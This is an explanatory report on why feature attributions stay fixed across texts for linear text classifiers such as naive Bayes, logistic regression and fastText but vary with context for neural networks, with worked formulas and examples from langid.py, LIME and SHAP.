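# Why feature attributions are context-independent for linear text models but context-dependent for neural ones

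## What is a feature attribution, and which models are being compared?

Text classifiers, such as spam filters and tools that identify the language of a web page, are programs that sort texts into categories. A feature attribution explains one of a classifier's decisions by giving each piece of the text (a character, a word, a short string) a number for how far it pushed the classifier towards its answer. Software usually shows these numbers as coloured highlighting. Developers use attributions to find errors and bias in a model, and users may check them before relying on a prediction. This report compares attributions for linear models, where a piece of text contributes the same amount wherever it appears, with those for neural networks, where its contribution depends on the text around it.

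In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to sort posts from online discussion groups into twenty topics. These included a linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses how often each word occurs, and a small neural network, which processes words in neighbouring pairs. The two were about equally accurate on 7,532 test posts, at 80.10% and 80.19% respectively. The researchers then took a post from the space group that both models had classified correctly and coloured its words by their contribution to the topic "medicine". In the SVM's version, "the", "is" and "of" had large scores, while "sickness", "mental" and "distress" counted against medicine. In the network's version, fewer words were coloured, mostly ones with a relevant meaning.

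Under the SVM, every occurrence of a word in the post had the same score, whereas under the network each occurrence had its own. Whether "sickness" would count the same in the next post as in this one depends on how each model gets from a text to a prediction.

### From a text to a prediction

Before either model processes a text, software splits it into characters or into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive characters or words. For example, "ao" is a character bigram (n = 2), and "not good" is a word bigram. A feature is a quantity computed from the text and given to the model. In linear models, it is most often the count of one n-gram. Many systems instead use TF-IDF values, which multiply the count by log(N/d), where N is the number of training texts and d is the number that contain the n-gram. This gives little weight to n-grams that appear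 in nearly every text.

A linear text model multiplies each feature value by a fixed number, the weight, and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)}=\beta_0+\sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in text $x$, $\beta_j$ is its weight and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The left-hand side is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of class $a$'s probability to class $b$'s. The log odds are 0 when the two classes are equally likely and about 2.2 when $a$ has a probability of 0.9 and $b$ has 0.1.

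*Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (Handler, Blodgett and O'Connor, 2016) describes two common classifiers that use a weighted sum, naive Bayes and logistic regression. In naive Bayes, the weight of an n-gram is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in one class to its probability in the other. Logistic regression fits all the weights together. A linear SVM also produces a weighted sum, but its score can't be read directly as a probability.

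Handler and his co-authors used the form to diagnose why the language identifier langid.py, a naive Bayes model over character n-grams, labelled many English tweets containing "lmao" as Portuguese. They coloured each character by the summed weights of all the n-grams covering it, and traced the error to "ao", a common Portuguese ending.

A neural text model starts from embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each character or token (300 numbers per word in the network of Arras and colleagues). Hidden layers then combine the embeddings of different positions and apply non-linear functions, such as $\max(0,z)$, which returns $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The last layer is usually linear again:

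$$F(x)=v_0+\sum_k v_k\,h_k(x)$$

The $v_k$ are fixed weights and the $h_k(x)$ are the outputs of the last hidden layer. With two classes, $F$ can be the log odds directly. With more than two, the network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the log odds between those classes. Both kinds of model therefore end in a weighted sum on the log-odds scale, but the linear model weights $x_j$, the count of one n-gram, while the network weights $h_k(x)$, which may depend on the whole text.

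Architectures that fit this description vary a good deal. The character-level network in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015) takes up to 1,014 characters from a 70-character alphabet and passes them through nine layers. Whether it outperformed linear models depended on the amount of training data. With 120,000 news articles, the best linear model over n-grams misclassified 7.64% of test texts and the best character-level network misclassified 9.51%. With 3.6 million Amazon reviews, the error rates were 7.98% for the linear model and 4.93% for the network.

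fastText, a widely used classification tool, is a linear text model even though it has embeddings and a hidden layer. It averages the embeddings of a text's words, each built partly from the embeddings of the word's character n-grams, and passes the average through one linear layer, with no non-linear step in between. In language identification, the score for each language therefore splits into one term per word, and these terms "simply add up" (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026, *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*), apart from the division by the number of words.

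### Where the two kinds of model are in use

Linear classifiers are still used where the volume of text is very large. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) describe fastText-based models in *OpenLID-v3* as the de facto standard for language identification in large-scale corpus processing. FineWeb 2 and HPLT 3.0, two of the largest multilingual collections for training language models, both depend on them. langid.py is also still in use. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) used it as a quick filter for stray English lines while building a benchmark of 109 languages. Outside language identification, Żatuchin (2026) trained a logistic regression on character n-grams of length two to four in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*. Given the first 800 characters of an answer, the model identified which of five AI systems had written it, with 97.84% accuracy.

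Neural classifiers are common where speed matters less. Yılmaz, Taşdemir and Gözay (2026), in *MoganBert-TR*, call encoder models, the family of neural networks that includes BERT, the de facto backbone of classification pipelines. Their own pipeline for filtering Turkish web pages uses both neural and linear classifiers. A fine-tuned BERT judged quality well but handled only about 96.5 documents a second, so the team trained a fastText model, which is linear, on some 480,000 of BERT's keep-or-discard decisions. The fastText model agreed with BERT on 94.4% of decisions in unseen data and ran at about 8,880 documents a second. Similarly, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes using a fastText model trained to imitate transformer classifiers to sort web documents into 24 topics. In such pipelines, an explanation must specify which model it is about, because the fastText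 model gives each feature a fixed weight and the network it imitates does not.

### What an attribution measures

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a formal definition. Take a model $F$, an input $x$ with $n$ features, and a second input $x'$, the baseline. An attribution is a list of numbers $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$ to the prediction $F(x)$ relative to the baseline. The baseline is there because giving credit to a cause means comparing the outcome with what would have happened without it. For text networks they recommend an input whose embeddings are all zero, which corresponds to no actual text. Other methods compare with an average over many texts. In many methods the attributions add up exactly to the difference between the two outputs:

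$$\sum_i a_i = F(x)-F(x')$$

Changing the baseline changes the difference in output that the scores divide up, so scores from two texts are comparable only if they use the same baseline and the same output scale. INTERPRETO, a software library for explaining transformer models (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), uses logits by default because converting them to probabilities makes each class's score depend on the scores of all the others.

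An attribution is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one prediction. A global explanation describes a model's behaviour over all texts, as the full table of weights does for a linear model. Linear models have local explanations too. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) point out in *Many Faces of Feature Importance* that a list of an SVM's most important words for one review is local, since it can include only words that the review contains. The two kinds of explanation are not interchangeable, because a word that matters a great deal across a collection may have no effect in a particular text.

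Integrated gradients is the method that Sundararajan and colleagues derived from their definition:

$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients accumulates the output's sensitivity to feature $i$ along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. Sensitivity at the input alone can be misleading. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, which would suggest that $x$ had no effect, but integrating from a baseline of 0 gives $x$ the full contribution of 1. In a text network, each $x_i$ is a single number within an embedding, so a token's score is the sum of the scores for all the numbers in its embedding.

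Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a set $N$ of $n$ features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known. In plain terms: add the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that feature $i$ makes when its turn comes. A classifier cannot normally run with half its inputs unknown. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore define $f(S)$ as the expected output given the features in $S$. The result is SHAP, and its baseline is the model's average prediction. Because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, software usually estimates the values from a sample.

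LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It deletes words from the text at random, records the classifier's output for each damaged copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs:

$$\hat g=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Each $z$ is a copy of the text with some words removed, and $z'$ records which words remain. The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more influence to copies close to the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many words the fitted model may use. The fitted model $\hat g$ is called a surrogate model, and its weights are the attributions. These weights describe the classifier being explained only near this one text, and LIME fits new ones for the next text, so it is a mistake to read them as the weights of a linear classifier, even though they look the same.

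### Context-independence, and two questions it leaves open

Hold the model, the attribution method, the baseline and the output scale fixed, and write $a_j(x)$ for the attribution of feature $j$ in text $x$. The attribution is context-independent if, for every pair of texts $x$ and $y$,

$$x_j=y_j\ \Rightarrow\ a_j(x)=a_j(y)$$

So $a_j$ depends only on the feature's own value. The condition applies only when that value is the same in both texts. If "orbit" occurs once in one post and three times in another, its attribution in a linear model over raw counts is three times as large in the second (against an empty text as baseline), which does not violate the condition. For a neural model, the comparison is between texts that contain the same token. Linear models satisfy the condition on the log-odds scale because their output is a sum of one-feature terms. Neural models in general do not, because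 features can interact to produce an effect that none of them produces alone.

Whether an attribution is context-independent does not determine whether it is correct. A method that scored every word zero would be context-independent but useless, while scores that vary from text to text may accurately reflect what a network computed. Arras and colleagues tested correctness by deleting words in order of their scores and tracking how the network's accuracy changed. Sundararajan and colleagues note that in such tests the output may fall only because the altered input resembles nothing in the training data.

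Sometimes there is no single right answer to test against. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zeros and an input of $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley values split it equally. Attributions for real classifiers also depend on the method. Lai and colleagues list the ten most important words in a short restaurant review for an SVM and for BERT. When the words are ranked using the models' own internals (the size of the weights in the SVM, attention values in BERT), the two lists share only "quick". When they are ranked using LIME, the lists share "and", "fresh" and "favorite".

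Context-independence is also different from stability under retraining. Refitting a linear model to a new sample of texts will probably change the weight of "ao", but the change will be the same in every text, and each of the two models is context-independent on its own. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs on all inputs receive identical attributions. This rules out differences due to internal wiring, but attributions can still change if retraining yields a network with different outputs.

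LIME deletes words at random, so its scores can vary between runs on the same text. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty in LIME's fitting procedure should not be overlooked. A difference in a word's LIME score between two texts is therefore evidence of context-dependence only when it is larger than the difference between repeated runs.

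## Why does an n-gram carry the same weight in every text in a linear model?

The log odds of a linear text model are a constant plus one product for each n-gram, $\beta_0+\sum_j\beta_jx_j$. Take any text and raise the count of n-gram $j$ by one while every other count stays as it was. Subtracting the old log odds from the new ones gives

$$\Big(\beta_0+\beta_j(x_j+1)+\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_kx_k\Big)-\Big(\beta_0+\beta_jx_j+\sum_{k\neq j}\beta_kx_k\Big)=\beta_j$$

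Adding one occurrence of n-gram $j$ changes the log-odds by $\beta_j$, however long the text is, because the terms for all the other n-grams cancel. Each occurrence therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_j}$. For example, a weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, whether they were 1 to 100 or 50 to 1.

The cancellation works for any additive model, meaning one whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature. A developer might replace each count with its logarithm, or with 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". Handler and colleagues note that such changes often improve accuracy but mean that each occurrence of an n-gram no longer has the same effect. The fifth "ao" may add less than the first, or nothing. How much it adds still depends only on how many times "ao" occurs, not on the rest of the text.

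### The weight in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes arrives at the same sum from probabilities. It assumes that, within a class, each token occurs independently of the others, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Bayes' rule multiplies this product by $\pi_a$, the probability of class $a$ before anyone looks at the text. Dividing the result for class $a$ by the result for class $b$ and taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

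$$\log\frac{P(a\mid w_1,\dots,w_T)}{P(b\mid w_1,\dots,w_T)}=\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(w_t\mid a)}{P(w_t\mid b)}$$

An n-gram that occurs $x_j$ times contributes the same logarithm $x_j$ times. Its weight $\beta_j$ is therefore the log ratio of its probabilities in the two classes, and $\beta_0$ is $\log(\pi_a/\pi_b)$. Suppose that "ao" makes up 0.8% of the bigrams in Portuguese training texts and 0.1% in English ones. Its weight is then $\log 8\approx 2.08$. The bigram adds 2.08 to the Portuguese score of a tweet with one "lmao" and 4.16 to that of a tweet with two, even if every other word is plainly English.

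The independence assumption is false for real language, and more obviously so for overlapping n-grams such as "ma" and "ao", which share a letter. Handler and colleagues point out that naive Bayes over n-grams is no longer a proper probability model of the text, though people use it widely. The false assumption can make the probabilities wrong, but the classifier still computes its score by adding a fixed weight for each n-gram. That weight is the same in every text, even where a word's meaning plainly depends on its neighbours.

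Logistic regression has the same form but doesn't make the assumption. Training fits its weights jointly, so the weight for "ao" depends on which other n-grams the model includes, and two n-grams that nearly always occur together may split the weight between them. After training, though, the weights are constants, as in naive Bayes.

### What the attribution methods return

Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values can give quite different scores for a neural network, but when applied to the log odds of a linear model, each reduces to a short formula containing $\beta_j$.

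The gradient, which measures the output's sensitivity to a feature, is simply $\beta_j$. As Sundararajan and colleagues observe, people who debug linear models usually inspect the product of weight and feature value, $\beta_jx_j$, which also takes account of how often the n-gram occurs. Since the gradient is the same at every point between the baseline and the text, the integral in integrated gradients is $\beta_j$ and the attribution is

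$$a_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\beta_j\,d\alpha=\beta_j(x_j-x'_j)$$

With an empty text as the baseline, $x'_j=0$ and the result is again $\beta_jx_j$.

For Shapley values, assume that the features are statistically independent, so that learning one count reveals nothing about another. Before feature $j$ joins the set of known features, the model's expected output contains the term $\beta_jE[x_j]$, where $E[x_j]$ is the average count. Afterwards it contains $\beta_jx_j$. The change is the same whichever features joined earlier, so averaging over all the possible orders makes no difference:

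$$\phi_j=\beta_j\big(x_j-E[x_j]\big)$$

Lundberg and Lee state this formula as a corollary of their main theorem. It gives even an absent n-gram a score, $-\beta_jE[x_j]$, because the n-gram's value of zero differs from its average.

Take an n-gram with a weight of 0.5 and an average count of 0.4, and two texts that contain it three times and once.

| Method | Formula | Three occurrences | One occurrence | Difference |
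|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $\beta_j$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight times value | $\beta_jx_j$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | $\beta_j(x_j-0)$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Shapley values, independent features | $\beta_j(x_j-E[x_j])$ | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The last three methods give different scores but the same difference in score between the texts, because the baseline cancels in the subtraction. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different attributions for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ because the effect of raising $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, so the order or path matters. A linear model is a sum, so the effect of raising one input doesn't depend on the others, and this difference doesn't arise.

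### LIME on a linear model

LIME, which fits a surrogate model to the outputs for damaged copies of a text, arrives at the same products on a linear model over word counts. It always deletes all the occurrences of a word together. Let $z_j$ be 1 for a copy that keeps word $j$ and 0 for a copy that has lost it. The log odds for the copy are

$$\beta_0+\sum_j(\beta_jx_j)\,z_j$$

which is already a linear function of the $z_j$. A linear fit can reproduce it exactly, and the coefficient of word $j$ is $\beta_jx_j$, apart from a slight shrinkage caused by LIME's penalty on large coefficients.

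*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves the equivalent result for images, where LIME paints over patches instead of deleting words. For a linear function of the pixels, a patch's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between its original value and the value painted over it. In a test on a handwritten digit, a patch where the model's weights were high but the image was black had a coefficient of zero, as the formula predicts.

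The same paper also suggests how this agreement weakens in non-linear models. It compared the five image patches that LIME ranked highest with the five that integrated gradients ranked highest, and measured overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The average overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for one with twelve layers, and 0.35 for InceptionV3, an image classifier with 159 layers. Choosing patches at random would give about 0.05. The largest networks classified different images from the smaller ones, so depth may not account for the whole decline.

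Text classifiers often use TF-IDF values that the software rescales for each text, so that their squares add up to 1. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what LIME returns for a linear model over such values:

$$\text{LIME coefficient of word } j\;\approx\;1.36\times\beta_j\times\text{TF-IDF}_j$$

The factor of 1.36 comes from the rescaling. Because the rescaling keeps the total fixed, deleting words raises the values of the words that remain. Among copies that keep word $j$, its value rises by a factor of about 1.22 on average. Among copies that keep both $j$ and another given word, the factor is about 1.15, because those copies have usually lost fewer words. The regression combines the two as $3\times1.22-2\times1.15\approx1.36$. Without the rescaling, both factors would be 1 and the result would be $3-2=1$, in line with the exact argument for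 word counts. The factor of 1.36 applies to every word, so it doesn't change the ranking.

Mardaoui and Garreau derived the formula for texts with many distinct words, none of them dominant, and for an infinitely large bandwidth. The bandwidth controls how quickly a copy loses influence on the fit as it loses words. They then ran LIME 100 times at its default settings (a bandwidth of 0.25 and 5,000 copies) on a Yelp review with 29 distinct words, using a linear model with randomly drawn weights. The coefficients matched the formula closely. Raising the bandwidth to 0.35 changed little, but at 0.05 the formula overestimated the size of the coefficients. The formula is for the weighted sum itself and doesn't apply unchanged to the class probability that LIME ordinarily explains.

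The bandwidth can matter much more than this. Mardaoui and Garreau show that LIME's coefficient for the word "came" in a review is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the bandwidth determines whether a user would conclude that the word counted for or against the prediction. The developers of ELI5, an open-source library for inspecting classifiers, also warn that changing the size of the neighbourhood can produce opposite explanations.

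Mardaoui and Garreau do not name the classifier behind this plot, so it isn't evidence that linear models have the problem. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), which studies the version of LIME for tables of numbers, shows a similar reversal for a non-linear model, a kernel regressor trained on wine data. It also proves that for linear models the size of the coefficients does not depend on the bandwidth. The exact fit on word counts also rules out a reversal. On rescaled TF-IDF values the argument is only approximate, and the coefficient of a word whose own weight is close to zero might still change sign.

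Other settings can distort LIME even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that LIME's coefficients for a linear function are proportional to the function's gradient, but that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features. The version for tables first sorts each feature's values into bins, four by default. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, using five bins for an example near the middle of the range brought all of LIME's coefficients for a linear model close to zero. Text LIME has no bins, so this failure does not affect word scores.

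Researchers can also use a linear model to test an explanation method, because the model's true contributions are known. In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) ranked the words of each review by weight times TF-IDF value in a logistic model and checked which of the top words LIME and Anchors recovered. LIME's overlap with the true list was between 0.94 and 0.96 on three collections of reviews. Anchors, which returns a rule instead of scores, had an overlap of 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp reviews and 0.22 on IMDB film reviews.

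Anchors looks for the shortest set of words that, with high probability, is enough to keep the model's decision the same when other words are removed. In a linear model that gave "good" a weight of 5, "love" a weight of −1 and all other words zero, LIME scored both words and Anchors returned only "good". Anchors was correct, because "good" was enough to secure the decision. The agreement between methods on linear models therefore applies to methods that divide the output among the words, but not to every kind of explanation.

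### Reading a table of weights

Since the weights never change, a list of them together with the constant is a complete description of the model. Anyone can use it to recompute any prediction by hand. ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial, prints part of such a list for a logistic regression on word counts. The model sorts posts from four online discussion groups and has 35,788 word weights for each topic. It classified 89.1% of 1,502 test posts correctly. These are some of its largest weights:

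| Topic | Words that count in favour | Words that count against | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | mathew 1.991, keith 1.925, atheism 1.834, psuvm 1.696, psu 1.594 | rutgers −1.686 | −10.453 |
| Graphics | graphics 1.702, images 0.825, files 0.798, software 0.786 | none among the largest | −1.379 |
| Medicine | pitt 2.016, doctor 1.951, disease 1.697, treatment 1.655 | graphics −2.171, god −1.764 | −5.013 |
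| Christianity | rutgers 1.193, church 1.030, christians 1.021 | host −1.243, nntp −1.181, posting −0.894 | −0.258 |

Each row describes one topic against the other three combined. One occurrence of "doctor" adds 1.951 to the log odds of medicine, which multiplies the odds by about 7. One occurrence of "graphics" divides them by about 9. Adding both words once to a post lowers its log odds of medicine by 0.22, whatever else the post contains.

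For a test post about kidney stones, the words contribute 8.958 in favour of medicine. Adding the constant of −5.013 gives log odds of 3.945, or odds of about 52 to 1. The same post's words contribute −6.899 to Christianity. Nearly half of that comes from the three words in the header line "nntp-posting-host", which have a combined weight of −3.318 in the table, although the line only records where the message came from and has nothing to do with kidney stones or religion.

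The same problem is visible in other weights without reading a post. The strongest word for medicine is "pitt", ahead of "doctor", and the strongest for Christianity is "rutgers". Both are fragments of email addresses. The words "psuvm" and "psu" appear to be fragments too, and "mathew" and "keith" look like the names of frequent posters. Because a word has the same weight in every text, "pitt" in the sender's address moves a message towards medicine even if the message is about computer graphics.

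The tutorial then removes headers and footers from both the training and the test posts and fits the model again. Accuracy falls to 85.2%, but this is probably a better estimate of how the model would do on messages from elsewhere. For the kidney-stone post, the log odds of medicine drop from 3.945 to 0.031, and highlighting shows high weights on words such as "do" and "my". Leaving out very common words raises accuracy to 87.1%.

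A later model in the tutorial, a linear classifier over single words and word pairs, scores 89.9% on the cleaned posts. Its strongest features for Christianity still include "rutgers" and "rutgers edu", with weights of 2.977 and 2.963. A search of the training posts shows that people quoted earlier messages in their replies, which put the address "athos.rutgers.edu" in the body of the text, so removing headers did not delete it. The tutorial suggests deleting quoted text, or replacing every email address with a single placeholder, before training again.

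## When does a score change with context even in a linear model?

In a linear text model, an n-gram has the same weight in every text. But explanation software often displays something else that can vary with the surrounding text, such as a colour for each character, a change in probability or a Shapley value.

### Character scores from overlapping n-grams

To colour a text, Handler and colleagues give each character the sum of the weights of all the n-grams that cover it. Suppose a model over character bigrams has invented weights of 0.1 for "ma", 1.2 for "ao", −0.4 for "ha", −0.6 for "as" and zero for all others. The letter "a" then scores 1.3 in "lmao", where "ma" and "ao" cover it, and −1.0 in "has", where "ha" and "as" cover it.

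An n-gram that covers a character can start up to n−1 places before it or end up to n−1 places after it, so the character's score depends on that many neighbours on each side. In a model with n-grams of two to four characters, such as Żatuchin's, nine n-grams cover a character in the middle of a text, and its score can change with any of the three characters on either side but not with characters further away. The model's features still have constant weights, but a single character is not one of those features. A bigram, for example, is in effect an interaction between two characters, stored as one feature.

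The sums also count each n-gram once for every character it covers. The letters of "lmao" score 0, 0.1, 1.3 and 1.2, which add up to 2.6, although the word contributes only 1.3 to the log odds. In a model with n-grams of different lengths, a four-character n-gram counts four times and a bigram twice, so the colours exaggerate the share of the longer ones. Dividing each weight equally among the characters it covers would correct the total. The letter "a" would then score 0.65 in "lmao" and −0.5 in "has", so its score would still depend on its neighbours.

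The undivided sum is closer to the effect of deleting a character, since deletion destroys every n-gram that covers the character. But deletion also creates new n-grams. Deleting the "a" from "lmao" leaves "lmo", which contains the bigram "mo". If "mo" had a weight of 0.5, the log odds would fall by 0.8 instead of 1.3. Handler and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores this, and add that the shortened text would probably be unlikely anyway.

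### The langid.py errors

Handler and colleagues used these colours to study how langid.py handles Twitter messages. They started with tens of millions of public messages sent from the United States and selected users whose language is statistically associated with neighbourhoods with large African-American populations. They kept only messages in Latin-1 characters, which excludes emoji and should make the language easier to identify. langid.py labelled 17% of these users' messages as non-English, but nearly all of those were in English.

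The colours showed that short strings were causing errors. The "ao" in "lmao" counted towards Portuguese, and the "nna" in "gonna", "wanna" and "finna" (short for "fixing to") counted towards Irish Gaelic. langid.py labelled "finna go get a haircut" as Irish. Many messages also contained very few of the n-grams that langid.py uses, partly because its developers had kept only a selection. An n-gram has the same weight in a long article as in a three-word tweet, but the tweet may contain few other n-grams to outweigh it.

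*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) found that, with emoji removed, langid.py labelled 13.2% of tweets aligned with African-American English as non-English, against 7.6% of white-aligned tweets. In hand-checked samples, most of the tweets labelled non-English were English. Weights that don't vary with context can therefore still produce more errors for one group of writers than for another, because the groups use different n-grams.

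### Length normalisation

scikit-learn's *TfidfVectorizer*, a common tool for turning texts into features, by default rescales each text's TF-IDF values so that their squares add up to 1. The value of word $j$ is then

$$x_j=\frac{m_jv_j}{\sqrt{\sum_k m_k^2v_k^2}}$$

where $m_j$ is the word's count and $v_j$ is larger for rarer words. The sum in the denominator runs over all the words in the text, so every other word affects $x_j$.

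Suppose a text has four different words, each occurring once and all equally rare. Each word has a value of $1/\sqrt4=0.5$. In a text of 100 such words, each has a value of 0.1. A word with weight 3 therefore adds 1.5 to the log odds of the short text and 0.3 to those of the long one, although it occurs once in both.

Deleting a word can change the score even if the word's weight is zero. If the four words have weights of 3, 1, 1 and 0, the weighted sum is $5\times0.5=2.5$. Deleting the last word raises the values of the other three from 0.5 to $1/\sqrt3\approx0.577$ and the sum to 2.89.

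This is consistent with the formal definition of context-independence, which compares texts where the feature has the same value. The model is still linear in the rescaled values but not in the counts, so a word that occurs once in each of two texts can get different scores, which will probably surprise a reader. Comparisons within a text are safer because the rescaling multiplies every word's value by the same positive factor, which changes neither the signs nor the ranking of the scores. fastText behaves similarly because it divides by the number of words.

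### Log and presence-only counts

scikit-learn also has options, both off by default, to replace a count $m$ with $1+\ln m$ or with 1 for "present". With a weight of 2 and no rescaling, the contributions are as follows:

| Occurrences | Raw count | Log count | Presence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.39 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.22 | 2 |

With log counts, the second occurrence adds 1.39 and the fifth only 0.45. If software colours individual occurrences by dividing the total equally among them, an occurrence scores 2 when it is the only one in the text and 1.04 when there are five.

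Deletion tests can also mislead here. With presence-only counts, deleting one of two occurrences of an n-gram changes nothing, so the n-gram would seem irrelevant, but deleting both lowers the log odds by 2.

### The probability scale

A classifier converts log odds $z$ into a probability with the formula $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Adding one n-gram with a weight of 1 has these effects:

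| Probability before | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.94 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 3.94 | 0.981 | 0.031 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 7.91 | 0.9996 | 0.0006 |

The change in probability depends on the starting probability, which depends on all the other n-grams in the text. Since LIME usually explains the class probability, its score for a word can differ between two texts even when the classifier is a logistic regression over plain counts.

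The last row is realistic for naive Bayes. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) gives two tweets in African-American English that langid.py classified as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. This may be partly because naive Bayes treats overlapping n-grams as separate pieces of evidence. Deleting any one n-gram from such a tweet might barely change the probability, although some of the n-grams may have large weights.

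With more than two classes, the log odds must also compare two particular classes for an n-gram's contribution to stay the same across contexts. For example, an n-gram might add 1 to the scores of both Portuguese and Spanish relative to English. The log odds of Portuguese against all other languages then rise by about 1 in a tweet where English is the only likely alternative, but hardly change in one where Spanish is. The log odds of Portuguese against English rise by exactly 1 in both tweets.

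### Shapley values that condition on correlated features

The formula $\beta_j(x_j-E[x_j])$ for Shapley values in a linear model assumes independent features. Real n-gram counts are correlated, so there are two ways to compute the model's expected output when only some features are known. The interventional method fills in the unknown features from texts in general, while the conditional method uses only texts that match the known features.

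Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that the interventional method still gives the same formula, however strongly the features are correlated. The conditional method doesn't. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula

$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\big)$$

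The second feature's value, $x_2$, now appears in the first feature's score. Let the features be the standardised counts of "ma" and "ao", with a correlation of 0.6, and let "ma" have a value of 1:

| Weight of "ma" | Weight of "ao" | Value of "ao" | Interventional score of "ma" | Conditional score of "ma" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 1 | any | 0 | 0.3 |

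The first two rows are an exception to context-independence, since "ma" has the same value and weight in both but a different score. In the third row, "ma" receives credit even though it has zero weight in the model, because a high count of "ma" makes a high count of "ao" more likely.

Researchers disagree about whether to use the interventional or the conditional method. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional method for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional method for risk management because the interventional one evaluates the model on inputs that never occur. In text, such an input might contain the trigram "mao" but not the bigram "ao". This objection is weaker for a linear model, because raising a count has the same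 effect whether or not the input is possible.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional rankings depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults, then set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell far more when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the conditional one. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped in favour of correlated ones.

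Highlighting in a text classifier is usually meant to explain the classifier, which is closer to the loan test, so the interventional method seems the better choice. Lundberg and Lee also use it in practice, to approximate their conditional definition. Conditional values are hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which poorly describes n-gram counts that are mostly zero.

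### Weights that cancel out other features

Correlation also affects what a constant weight means. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two features, $x_1=s+d$ and $x_2=d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is unrelated to it. A linear model recovers the signal exactly with weights of 1 and −1. The second feature, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, has a weight as large in magnitude as the first, although it predicts nothing on its own.

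Overlapping n-grams can easily produce this pattern. Suppose "ao" occurs $s$ times in a tweet's Portuguese words and $d$ times in "lmao", and "lmao" is equally common in Portuguese and English tweets. A model with features for both can subtract the "lmao" count, $d$, from the total "ao" count, $s + d$, to recover $s$. The negative weight of "lmao" would then only cancel the misleading part of the "ao" count, and would not indicate which language uses "lmao" more.

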